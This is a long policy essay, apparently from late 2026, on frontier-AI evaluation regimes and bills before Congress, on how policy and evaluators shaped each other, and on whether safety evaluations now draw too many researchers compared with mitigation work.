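On 5 May CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* reported that it had also renegotiated its August 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit the administration's priorities. Developers often gave the centre versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, and the agreements allowed for testing in classified settings. The centre's 40 or so evaluations average about two a month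 since August 2024, a substantial workload for an organisation with $10 million a year.

Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on 2 June. It gives agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order expressly rules out using these provisions to create a licensing requirement.

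David Sacks, an influential adviser outside the White House, secured the 30-day limit and kept the order voluntary while others pushed for mandatory testing, according to a source quoted in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). PPC Land compares the order to Biden's, but the two create different work for evaluators. Biden's order required companies to report their own tests, whereas Trump's invited them to hand over their models for the government to test. The benchmark currently covers only cybersecurity, but an article in Just Security argues that it could become the foundation of a mandatory system, which would need a way to tell when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold.

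The system soon looked less voluntary. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which temporarily took them out of public use. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, saying the government had requested this. It got approval for a wide launch in July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to licensing without authority from Congress. CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that a White House official denied that the government approves releases. OpenAI's account is strong evidence that the government could delay a launch, but it does not show that test results determined the delay.

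Outsiders can't easily check, because the administration completed its testing framework in August but kept it private. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that it was still unpublished in September. It remained unpublished in October, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that it was unclear which models the framework covered. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two pieces are one critic's view. The secrecy makes it impossible to say how many people work on the framework or how much of their work goes beyond cybersecurity.

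The administration also turned to outside auditors. In September SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with the White House that contained four commitments and no dates. In early December they agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal team to monitor model safety, both by 31 December, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. They are to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by the end of January 2027. The promises are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. Auditors might also spend most of their time checking company procedures, which would lead to little new testing.

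The rules' binding requirements mostly cover tests that developers run themselves, and testing by outsiders still depends largely on the developer's consent.

| Instrument | Legal force | What it requires | Who tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley statement, 2023 | Voluntary | Cooperation on testing before and after release | Developers and governments |
| Biden's order, 2023–25 | Binding until revoked | Reports of red-teaming results | Developers |
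| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Voluntary | Tests against published thresholds | Developers, with outsiders "as appropriate" |
| Company frameworks, from 2023 | Voluntary | Repeated tests as models improve | Mostly developers |
| EU AI Act, from 2025 | Binding | Evaluation and adversarial testing | Developers |
| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | Voluntary way to comply | More detailed tests, including outside ones | Developers and outsiders, with exceptions |
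| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Binding | A published framework that the developer follows | Developers |
| Trump's order, June 2026 | Voluntary on paper | Early access to models with advanced cyber skills | Government |
| White House accord, 2026 | Voluntary | An external auditor | Auditors the company hires |

### Three proposals before Congress

Congress could change this pattern. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals, none of which is law. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create an evaluation system for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. All three would leave stronger state laws in place.

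The proposals differ over who would do the testing. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use or release. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release but leave the tests to independent verification organisations. The FRONTIER Act would also use independent organisations but would not set binding federal safety standards. Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) announced the original version in July. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised it, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new bill.

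These choices would direct demand for evaluations to different employers. Under SAFE, the government would need many more technical staff and would have to recruit them on public salaries. MONITOR and FRONTIER would create a market for private evaluators, who could pay more but would need safeguards against becoming too close to the companies they test. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on another plan for federal regulation, suggests that because there are only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private industry from nothing. It also warns that a testing requirement would be effective only if the government's centre had enough staff and tools to keep up with every release. Without them, a law could create demand for evaluations that nobody is able to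 meet.

SAFE would also create demand for measuring how fast models' capabilities grow, which existing rules barely cover. The regulator could make companies set limits on that rate and stay within them. Current tests are poorly suited to measuring it because models often reach the top of the scale within a year or two. Most of SAFE's measures would take 18 months to come into effect, so even if Congress passed it early in 2027, the main hiring would probably come in 2028.

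### How far policy steered the choice of topics

The rules name a short list of risks, with a few differences at the edges.

| Rule or framework | Chemical and biological weapons | Cyberattack | Autonomy or loss of control | Other risks named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's order, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Software used to influence events |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Persuasion |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Biological | Yes | Yes | AI research ability |
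| Anthropic, October 2024 | Yes | Watched, but no threshold | AI research ability | – |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Yes | Yes | AI self-improvement | – |
| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Harmful manipulation |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Serious crimes by an AI acting without oversight |
| Trump's order, June 2026 | No | Yes | No | – |

The "Risks" teams at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) are divided along very similar lines. This could be because rules steer research, but the rule-makers may instead have copied what evaluators were already doing. The Bletchley summit offers some support for both explanations. Delegates discussed misuse in one session, which the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) summarises, and loss of control in another, and the British taskforce was already working on both.

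Persuasion is a more useful case because the rules differ on it. Google DeepMind published persuasion tests in March 2024 but left the topic out of its framework two months later. That framework included biological risk, which the March tests had not covered, so the company was not just listing tests it already had. OpenAI began tracking persuasion as a category in 2023 and dropped it in 2025. The EU then named harmful manipulation in its code, and that September Google DeepMind added it to its own framework. This sequence suggests that the European code helped keep the topic in company frameworks, although Google DeepMind may have had its own reasons for adding it.

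Legal definitions can also steer research. Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, a catastrophic risk must involve large-scale death, injury or damage from a single incident. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that a draft federal bill left out the single-incident condition. A tester working to the state definition would concentrate on weapons and major cyberattacks. Under the federal draft, the tester would also have reason to study harm that builds up over thousands of small frauds.

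The 2025 changes to the British and American institutes come closest to testing whether policy steers research topics, because the governments changed the institutes' instructions while much of each organisation stayed in place. In February the British government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name. It told the institute to focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and to leave out bias and freedom of speech. The institute set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office, which oversees policing.

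Despite its new name, AISI expanded its research on misaligned AI, and that summer it launched a fund for outside alignment research. It has also kept a team that studies AI's influence on people. The new remit added crime and removed bias but left the central programme intact. It is uncertain how much the change affected work on bias, because Rumman Chowdhury, the best-known early recruit for work on social harms, had left a year before.

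The American change went further. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute as CAISI and criticised the use of safety as a pretext for regulation. He told the centre to assess foreign AI systems and concentrate on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. His examples did not include loss of control. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* covered the renaming alongside a Senate plan to withhold broadband money from states that regulated AI, a sign of the political climate at the time. The Senate dropped the plan a few weeks later.

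The centre's published tests changed accordingly. In late 2024 it had worked with its British counterpart to test models from Anthropic and OpenAI for skills in biology, cyberattacks and software development. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which measured, among other things, how often they repeated the Chinese Communist Party's narratives. The centre probably would not have chosen that topic without political instructions. Cyberattacks remained one of its topics throughout, which suggests that both administrations valued that work. However, much of the centre's testing is secret, so the published reports may not be typical.

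The centre's latest name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is probably a poor guide to its tests. The name reflects President Trump's campaign to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", which Hendrix (2026) examines in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*. A change in who oversees the staff could matter more. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), officials at the centre were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. The Associated Press report also describes concerns about their independence. If the White House can choose which models they test, it can influence their findings without changing the centre's official remit.

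### Evaluators who helped write the rules

There is a good case that evaluations work also influenced policy, especially at the start.

Barnes was promoting advance agreements on danger thresholds in early 2023, months before any company had adopted one. Her team then developed the idea of responsible scaling policies and discussed it with AI companies. The team published an explanation of the approach in September 2023, the same month Anthropic released the first such policy. These policies require repeated tests for dangerous capabilities, the work Barnes's team did.

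The May 2023 paper by Shevlane and colleagues was similarly influential because several of its authors later took jobs where they could put its proposals into practice. Jade Leung went to the British institute and Paul Christiano to the American one. Yoshua Bengio chaired one of the working groups that drafted the EU Code of Practice, and Markus Anderljung was vice-chair of another. Nitarshan Rajkumar, once the British department's only researcher with frontier AI experience, was a vice-chair in Bengio's group.

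If the same small group of people shaped both the rules and the tests, the match between them is not independent evidence that biological weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy are the right things to test. A legal duty to run evaluations also does not show that society needed more of them, since some of the people who held that view helped draft it.

Self-interest is one possible explanation for the overlap, because evaluators gain work when rules require tests. It doesn't fit METR very well, since METR takes no payment from AI companies for evaluations. A simpler explanation, which accounts for the overlap just as well, is that very few people in 2023 had thought in detail about how to test for catastrophic risks, and governments asked the ones who had. Even then, the drafters would be just as likely to overrate their own speciality.

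Organisations with a stake in testing are still lobbying for it. In September 2026 the research non-profit FAR.AI, which red-teams AI models, joined Americans for Responsible Innovation and other groups in a letter asking Senate leaders for mandatory, independent audits of AI models (ARI, 2026). Most signatories were campaign and consumer groups that would not get any of the work, so the demand had support well beyond evaluators. Fathom, which promotes private verification of AI, praised the FRONTIER Act, and its chief executive called for "a competitive market of independent verifiers" in a statement carried by Capitol Releases.

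AI companies also lobby, sometimes for weaker rules. Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill in October 2026. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder. That is one journalist's reading, but it suggests that developers who publish if-then commitments don't always want strict rules to back them up.

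Evaluators' influence has also had limits. They did not choose to revoke Biden's order or to change the American institute's remit. The cyber-only benchmark of June 2026 gave the key decision to the NSA, a spy agency with its own experts, and Sacks helped to keep the scheme voluntary. Evaluators seem to have supplied the basic design of thresholds and tests and the first list of risks, while politicians and company executives decided how much force the rules would have and how much money would follow. Evaluators have had the least success with compulsory outside testing, which by early December 2026 existed only in proposals before Congress and, with exceptions, in a European code that developers can decline to sign.

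## How large a share of safety research evaluations became

Evaluations make up between 2% and two-thirds of AI safety work, depending on what one counts. The lowest figure comes from papers at machine-learning conferences, and the highest from one funder's grants in a single year.

| What is counted | Evaluations | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff at safety organisations, 2025 | 100 | 620 | 16% |
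| The same, with AISI at its 2026 size | 150 | 670 | 22% |
| Conference papers on dangerous-capability evaluations, 2019–2026 | 55 | 2,328 | 2% |
| The same, plus red-teaming | 341 | 2,328 | 15% |
| Safety papers from three AI companies, 2022–2024 | 9 | 80 | 11% |
| Papers and blog posts, 2024–2025 | 183 | About 800 | 23% |
| Grants and government budgets, 2005–2026 | $97 million | $764 million | 13% |
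| Open Philanthropy's technical safety grants, 2024 | – | – | About two-thirds |

### Staff

The most detailed public headcount dates from September 2025. It lists 70 organisations that do technical AI safety research and gives an estimate of the full-time equivalents (FTEs) at each, counting two half-time researchers as one. The active organisations had 620 FTEs in total. Only three were in the evaluations category, and they had 100 FTEs, or 16% of the total (50 at AISI, 31 at METR and 19 at Apollo Research). Organisations in the interpretability category had about 120.

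Updating the count of AISI's technical staff from 50 to about 100, its 2026 level, raises the evaluations share to 150 of 670, or 22%. This mixes figures from two years, and other organisations have probably grown too. It also counts AISI's alignment and control researchers as evaluators. If only half of AISI's technical staff work on evaluations, the share drops to 15%.

The headcount assigns each organisation to a single category, which leaves out evaluators inside AI companies. It puts all 40 of Anthropic's safety researchers under interpretability, OpenAI's 15 under language-model safety and Google DeepMind's 30 under miscellaneous research. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team and OpenAI's Preparedness team therefore add nothing to the evaluations total. If a third of those 85 people were evaluators, the 16% would become 21% and the 22% would become 27%. The total also excludes the American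 government's testing centre, because the compiler put it in a separate list of non-technical organisations.

Other omissions probably make the evaluations share look too high. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI objected that the list counts people at AI safety organisations rather than people who work on AI safety. It leaves out many Chinese groups and academics who do relevant research without calling it AI safety. The researcher's own centre had about 18 technical staff, but the list showed 10. Another reader noticed that the compiler's revisions kept raising the figures for earlier years, and suggested that the true total might be 50–100% higher. If so, and none of the missing people were evaluators, the share would be 8–11%.

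The individual estimates are also rough. The compiler looked at team pages, LinkedIn and published work, then made what he called an "intuitive guess". One organisation, Apart Research, appeared twice. Another version of the list totals 604, but that changes the evaluations share by less than a percentage point, far less than the choice of who counts as a safety researcher does.

### Conference papers

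Papers are easier to count than researchers. In 2026, researchers collected all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine-learning conferences. They used a language model to identify 2,328 safety papers from their titles and abstracts and assign each to one of 17 subfields. Only 55 of the safety papers, or 2.4%, were mainly about dangerous-capability evaluations, compared with 657 about interpretability and 457 about alignment training.

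Adding the 286 papers on red-teaming brings evaluations to 341 papers, or 15%, which is the fairer figure if red-teaming counts as evaluation, as Apollo treats it. Alignment evaluations had no separate subfield, so a paper that tested models for deception might be among the 34 on scheming and deception, or under alignment training if it also proposed a remedy. Including all 34 raises the share only to 16%.

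Evaluations did not crowd out mitigation, at least at these conferences. The subfields that most clearly belong to mitigation are alignment training, adversarial robustness (making models withstand attacks), safeguards, oversight, monitoring and control. Together they had 1,180 papers, about three and a half times as many as dangerous-capability evaluations and red-teaming combined.

Conferences are a poor place to look for evaluations, however. Anthropic itself published the Claude Opus 4 trial, AISI released its Mythos findings within days, and much of the American centre's testing is secret. A system card, the report a company publishes with a new model, can contain dozens of evaluations without adding to the number of conference papers. Evaluators have little reason to wait months for conference review, because test results are most useful around the time of a model's release.

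Some mitigation research also rarely appears at conferences. AI control, which tries to get useful work safely from models that might be misaligned, had only nine papers. But most mitigation research has no equivalent of the system card, so the conference count probably understates evaluations work more than it understates mitigation research.

The conference papers and the staff list also cover largely different people. Of the 954 safety papers from 2026 whose full text the researchers could retrieve, they found links to a known safety organisation or funder in only 150. Most of the others presumably came from academics and company researchers whom a list of safety organisations would miss. The 2% and the 16% can therefore both be roughly right.

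Safety evaluations made up a somewhat larger share of company papers than dangerous-capability work did of conference papers. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorted 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Nine were about safety evaluations, a category that covered both dangerous capabilities and alignment, while 31 were about improving the use of human feedback in training and 19 were about mechanistic interpretability. All three companies had promised regular testing by the end of this period, but much of the testing their frameworks required would not have been counted, because the study left out unpublished research and anything a company released in a form other than a paper.

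### Papers and blog posts together

*Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) covers a wider range of work from the year to November 2025, including blog posts and preprints as well as conference papers. It lists 183 items under evaluations, or 23% of about 800 links. Without the 57 items on red-teaming, evaluations would have 126, or 16%. Two headings are larger, with about 220 items on understanding and controlling the behaviour of current models and about 200 on interpretability. Some items appear under more than one heading, so the percentages are approximate.

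Of the 183 items, 34 are on capabilities in general, 13 on autonomy and 13 on deception. Only six are on weapons of mass destruction, even though biological and chemical weapons are near the top of almost every government and company list of dangerous capabilities. Secrecy could explain much of why so few are published, since detailed results might help an attacker, and companies and governments run many of these tests themselves.

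The review leaves out policy work, evaluations of general capabilities and most work on misuse. Excluding general capability evaluations makes the evaluations share smaller, while excluding misuse removes some evaluations and some work on safeguards. The reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry and said they were not specialists in almost any of the topics. A member of AE Studio, a company whose alignment research the review covered, reported that three of the outputs listed for the company had working links but invented titles, and that one listed critique did not seem to exist. These errors were outside the evaluations section, but readers could not tell how many other sections had the same problem.

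The review also loosely estimated that more than 500 people work on "iterative alignment", mostly in the company teams that train models further after their initial training. The staff list includes few of them. Adding 500 people to its total would cut the evaluations share from 16% to about 9%. Whether to add them is debatable, because the same training makes models both safer and more useful to customers. Someone who thinks safety research has neglected mitigation would probably say that companies would do most of this work anyway, for commercial reasons.

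### Grants

The strongest evidence of a tilt towards evaluations is Open Philanthropy's funding. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, a post on LessWrong, found that evaluations and benchmarking received two-thirds of Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety funding in 2024. Most of those grants came from its 2023 request for agent benchmarks. Other technical safety grants had fallen significantly. An Open Philanthropy employee who worked on these grants agreed with most of the analysis.

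That year was probably unusual, because the funder was paying out grants from a request designed to attract evaluations work. The analysis also left out technical training and other field-building that Open Philanthropy funded through a separate programme. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a 2026 dataset of the field's history, records about $28 million in technical grants for 2024 but notes that Open Philanthropy reported about $50 million. Two-thirds of $28 million is about $19 million, so if all the missing grants were for other work, the evaluations share would be 37%, still much higher than in any count of staff or papers.

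The same dataset combines grants from many funders with government programmes. It records $763.6 million since 2005, of which $96.7 million, or 13%, went to evaluations. Nearly all the evaluations money dates from 2024 and 2025, so evaluations make up a little under 30% of the roughly $335 million recorded from 2024 to mid-2026.

These percentages depend heavily on how the dataset classifies government money. It counts Britain's initial £100 million (about $125 million) for its AI taskforce as field-building. Moving that sum to evaluations would raise their share of all funding since 2005 from 13% to 29%. However, about two-thirds of the money already counted as evaluations consists of budgets for the Canadian and Australian institutes and the EU AI Office. Much of this money was still unspent, since the Canadian budget covers five years and the Australian one four, and these bodies will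 not spend all of it on tests.

The dataset omits some evaluations grants. It includes only $1.5 million for evaluations from Open Philanthropy, compared with the roughly $19 million implied by the analysis of Open Philanthropy's 2024 grants. The $96.7 million total also leaves out the roughly $17 million that Audacious Project donors committed to METR, and the dataset excludes all company spending. It is therefore better evidence that evaluations funding rose sharply than that it reached any particular share.

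### Change since 2023

A high share in one year does not show that researchers rushed into evaluations, and the staff list is a poor measure of growth because it uses each organisation's 2025 staff count for every year since it opened. For 2023, it counts 50 technical staff at AISI, although AISI's predecessor had only 14 researchers that autumn. It also shows the evaluations share falling from about 19% in 2023 to 16% in 2025, but only because other organisations opened in the meantime.

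A better starting point is the same compiler's 2022 estimate, which put the whole technical field at about 300 FTEs, very few of them evaluators. If the field then grew to 620, including 100 evaluators, evaluations accounted for about 31% of the added posts. The 2022 estimate may have been too low, since the newer list implies about 400 FTEs for that year. Starting from 400, evaluations accounted for about 46% of the growth. Either way, the rest of the field also grew, by roughly 120 to 220 FTEs. The rest of the field includes evaluators at the AI companies and most mitigation researchers.

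Company publications show a similar pattern. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,178 safety and reliability papers published by five AI companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. Company research increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing and evaluation, while attention to problems in deployed products, such as bias, declined. If evaluations displaced other research at the companies, it does not seem to have been mainly alignment research. But the paper's testing category included ordinary performance benchmarks as well as safety tests, and its analysis excluded system cards.

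Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, examined 2,182 safety papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Interpretability's share fell from 56% to 33%, while the combined share of robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling rose from 18% to 60%. Threat modelling is close to evaluation, but the other three are mainly ways of reducing risk, so most of this shift was probably towards mitigation rather than evaluation. Silva also found that 94% of the papers relied on automated metrics, so sorting papers by their main topic hides the evaluations that mitigation researchers do as part of their work.

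*AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogued 195 AI safety benchmarks. The number released each year rose from 14 in 2022 to a peak of 57 in 2023, then fell by 18% in 2024 and more steeply in 2025. Over the same two years, the number of safety papers on the preprint server arXiv rose from 890 to 3,813, according to the *Genealogy* dataset. New benchmarks therefore probably became a smaller part of safety research after 2023. However, the catalogue may have missed recent releases, and its counts would not show a shift from simple question sets to long agent tasks or trials with human participants, which take more people per test.

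New institutions and funding clearly surged between 2023 and 2025, and evaluations accounted for a large part of the growth in staff. The shift is much weaker in publications, perhaps because so many evaluations never become papers. Job adverts might date the hiring more precisely if companies used consistent job titles. Even then, a headcount would not show how many evaluators would otherwise have worked on mitigation.

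## The claim that evaluations are oversupplied relative to mitigation

Whether evaluations work drew too many researchers depends on what they would have achieved elsewhere. Counts of staff, papers and grants measure only how large the field became. The argument that it grew too large rests on three premises: researchers enter evaluations because the work is easy to start, the results often lead to no action, and the people involved could be doing mitigation research instead. All three have some support, but very few named researchers or funders say outright that too many people work on evaluations.

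### What relative oversupply means

Evaluations are oversupplied relative to mitigation if one more researcher would reduce risk more by moving to mitigation than by staying in evaluations. The average value of evaluations work doesn't settle this, because the first few people to test a new model may be indispensable while the hundredth adds very little.

Evaluations work grew quickly after 2023, but that is weak evidence of oversupply. The field started from almost nothing, so it could grow tenfold and still be too small.

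Poor quality is also ambiguous evidence, because it may come from having too few people on each test. Zach Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, gives the example of Meta, whose model scored 5% on a set of cyberattack tests. Other researchers repeated the tests with better elicitation and got 100%. Good elicitation takes labour, so preventing errors like this would probably require more evaluators. Other errors take little work to fix. Google DeepMind's score on its only test of AI research skill rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow the model several attempts.

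Some weaknesses of evaluations would remain however many people worked on them. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that when a model completes a task, testers know for certain that it can do at least that much, but not how far the ability carries over to other settings. Such limits support the claim that evaluations are oversupplied, because they reduce what an extra evaluator can contribute.

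Mitigation may also need many more people even if evaluations work does not have too many. If both fields should be twice their present size, moving people from one to the other leaves the total shortage unchanged.

A small model makes the comparison clearer. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are round ones chosen for convenience. Suppose there are E evaluators and M mitigation researchers, and the value of their work is

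V = w_e ln E + w_m ln M

The weights w_e and w_m represent how much evaluations and mitigation matter. The natural logarithm, ln, makes each extra person worth less than the one before, so going from 10 evaluators to 20 adds as much value as going from 100 to 200. With E evaluators and M mitigation researchers, the next evaluator adds about w_e/E and the next mitigation researcher about w_m/M, so evaluations are oversupplied if w_e/E is smaller than w_m/M. With 100 evaluators and 400 mitigation researchers, that is true only if w_e is less than a quarter of w_m.

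| Weight of evaluations compared with mitigation | Best division of 500 researchers | With 100 evaluators, evaluations are |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 250 evaluators, 250 in mitigation | Undersupplied |
| One half | 167 and 333 | Undersupplied |
| One quarter | 100 and 400 | In balance |
| One tenth | 45 and 455 | Oversupplied |

Critics therefore can't establish an oversupply of evaluators just by showing that mitigation matters more. Someone who thought mitigation was three times as important as evaluations should still want 125 evaluators, 25 more than the 100 in the model. The stakes may also be smaller than the intensity of the dispute suggests. If evaluations had only a tenth of mitigation's weight, moving the 55 surplus evaluators to mitigation would be worth about as much as hiring 20 new mitigation researchers.

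In this model, when the number of evaluators rises from 10 to 100, the next one adds a tenth as much value as the eleventh did. But growth alone can't show that the field has become too large, because the right size depends on the weights, which nobody has measured.

The model's biggest simplification is that it treats findings as valuable in themselves. In practice a finding reduces risk only if somebody acts on it, for example by adding a safeguard or delaying a release, so if nobody ever acted, every evaluator would be surplus. If evaluations would matter as much as mitigation when people always acted on the results, but people act on only one result in five, then evaluations have a fifth of mitigation's weight. That is below the threshold of a quarter, so evaluations are oversupplied.

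A shortage of people to fix faults also reduces the value of adding evaluators. For example, if evaluators found 200 serious faults a year and mitigation teams could fix only 120, another evaluator would mostly lengthen the queue of unfixed faults, unless the new faults were worse than those already in it. Another mitigation researcher would shorten the queue. If the teams could fix 300 faults a year, they would run out of known faults to fix, and more evaluators would help.

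### Work that is easy to start

Richard Ngo (2024), in *Twitter thread on AI safety evals*, worried that much of the work followed a bad argument: "Something must be done. This is something. Therefore this must be done." Ngo, who was then at OpenAI, said he was raising concerns rather than stating firm conclusions. He judged ideas for evaluations by four criteria and often saw proposals that failed all of them:

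- Researchers should be able to measure the thing rigorously. Tests of a model alone are a poor way to predict its effect on the economy, for instance, because so much depends on the world around it. The design should also be simple, since every arbitrary choice gives the designers another chance to get the result they want.
- The test should be informative across a wide range of ability. A single pass mark is useful only around the time that models reach it.
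- It should cover abilities that are clearly worrying, such as hacking and deception. Ngo thought that tests of automated AI research would worry only people who already believed AI could cause a catastrophe.
- It should motivate a useful response. If the designers don't know what a bad result should lead people to do, they may do more good by working that out first.

Anthropic's biological weapons trial of Claude Opus 4 meets most of Ngo's criteria. It tested an ability that almost everyone fears, it measured uplift, which is continuous, and the company had said in advance which safeguards would follow. The trial was weakest on rigour, because its groups were so small. Meeting the other criteria took a lot of skilled labour and a company willing to commit itself beforehand.

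In the replies to *Twitter thread on AI safety evals*, Daniel_Eth objected to the criterion about worrying abilities. Daniel_Eth argued that many people dismiss the risk because it sounds like science fiction, and that AI automating AI research would make it sound much less so. Politics has since moved somewhat in that direction. The draft SAFE AI Act includes limits on capability growth, which would need tests much like the ones Ngo doubted.

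Ngo also observed that evaluations are unusually easy to start, which can hide how hard they are to do well. He expected that, as in most science, a few pieces of work would be far better than the rest. Raemon, another reader, had thought of evaluations as something people do when they aren't making progress on harder problems, and learned from the thread that work can be easy to start but hard to finish. If quality is as uneven as Ngo expected, the number of evaluators is a poor guide to what the field produces. Moving a typical evaluator to mitigation would do little harm to evaluations work, but losing one of the few excellent ones could do a great deal.

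In *The Field of AI Alignment*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth (2024) described a way easy work could take over a field without anyone deciding that it should. He imagines two new researchers with a few months of funding. Alice studies how to make an AI reveal what it knows even when humans can't check the answer. She comes to understand why the problem is hard, sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves to another field. Bob works on debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge. He soon has small but tangible results, so he carries on and funders keep supporting him. Funders can see that he has produced something more easily than they can judge whether it makes human survival more likely.

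Some invented numbers show how strong this effect could be. Suppose 100 newcomers divide equally between a hard problem and an easy one. Each year, 80% of those on the easy problem produce enough to get their funding renewed, compared with 20% of those on the hard one. After two years, 32 people are left on the easy problem and two on the hard one. The easy problem then has 94% of the remaining researchers, although nobody judged it more important.

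Wentworth also offers a psychological explanation, which is that newcomers who see the central difficulty of a hard problem but no way to begin often switch to something easier and justify it afterwards. He blames this on recruitment through university clubs and would prefer to recruit people with roughly the technical skill of a physics postdoc.

Evaluations fit this selection model well, because nearly every test ends in a score that the researcher can publish. But Wentworth was writing about alignment research in general. He assumed that most of the field works on problems because they are easy, and he accepted that the easy problems could turn out to be the right ones. His example of easy work, debate, is mitigation research. An evaluator who followed his advice would not move to debate or to safety filters for current models, so his argument does little to support the claim that evaluations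 are crowded compared with mitigation as a whole.

Funders may also select for evaluations work. A grantmaker who pays for a benchmark can point to a finished product, whereas theoretical research may produce nothing visible. AI companies use benchmarks too, so funding them keeps relations with those companies friendly. This explanation is plausible, but it is speculation about funders' motives. The Open Philanthropy employee who answered criticism of its 2024 grants gave a different reason, that seeing what models can do and how fast they are improving makes people more willing to invest in safeguards.

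The claim that evaluations were easy to enter also fits 2023 less well than later years. *What I would do if I wasn't at ARC Evals*, written by a researcher there before the team became METR, attributes the popularity of mechanistic interpretability largely to its supply of introductory material and concrete project ideas. The researcher knew of no such list of project ideas for capability evaluations, so interpretability was the easier field for a newcomer in 2023. That changed over the next year or so, as Marius Hobbhahn promoted similar materials for evaluations and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) released its Inspect software.

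Some people who replied to *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, an essay critical of the whole approach, thought evaluations attract researchers because the work is socially easy, since it looks cooperative and doesn't set them against the AI companies.

If people entered evaluations work because the jobs were easy to get, the size of the field is poor evidence of its importance, since it would have grown whether or not the work was valuable. This doesn't show that those people should leave, because someone can choose a job for that reason and still be more useful there than anywhere else.

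### Results that nobody acts on

The second premise, that many evaluations change nothing, has better evidence. Stein-Perlman, who runs a website that tracks AI companies' safety practices, expected test results to have little effect on the companies' safeguards or their decisions about training and release. He thought good evaluations were better than nothing, but that the companies' safety frameworks were weak or at least vague.

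His review of company reports shows why. OpenAI ran four biology tests on its model o3. The model did well on one that was nearly saturated, meaning scores were almost too high to be informative, and matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI concluded that its models were close to being able to help novices make known biological threats, but did not explain why these scores meant they couldn't already do so. Google DeepMind reported six multiple-choice biology tests for Gemini 2.5 Pro with no human comparison. Neither company stated what score would have changed its conclusion. A test with no stated consequence fails Ngo's fourth criterion, and an outsider can't tell whether it influenced the decision.

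*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* argues that evaluation organisations' work makes sense only if the law forbids companies to deploy dangerous systems, and if those systems are not already too dangerous before deployment. Evaluators therefore depend on other people to get such laws passed. Its author knew of no case in which an outside evaluation had forced a company to do anything. The American government held up releases by Anthropic and OpenAI in June 2026, but there is no public evidence that test results were the reason.

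One answer is that evaluators make those laws easier to pass. A commenter on the same essay pointed out that if competent testers already exist, lawmakers only need to make voluntary testing mandatory. The three proposals before Congress do depend on somebody being able to run the tests. This is a reason to have some evaluators ready, but it doesn't establish how many are needed.

The Claude 4 models provide a more direct counterexample. In Anthropic's weapons-planning trial, Opus 4 gave participants much more help than Sonnet 4 did, and only Opus 4 received the stricter safeguards, as an if-then commitment should ensure. Stein-Perlman was unconvinced, because Anthropic did not say which of its many tests had led to the decision, and he called the thresholds in the uplift trial absurd. Still, the match between the trial results and the safeguards makes it likely that the results played some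 part.

Ngo expected model releases, demonstrations and warning shots (smaller incidents that alert people to a danger) to drive action much better than evaluations. The Trump administration changed course in April 2026 after Anthropic announced Mythos, which fits his forecast quite well. But the effect of the announcement is hard to separate from that of evaluations, since people knew Mythos was exceptionally good at cyberattacks partly because Anthropic and AISI had tested it.

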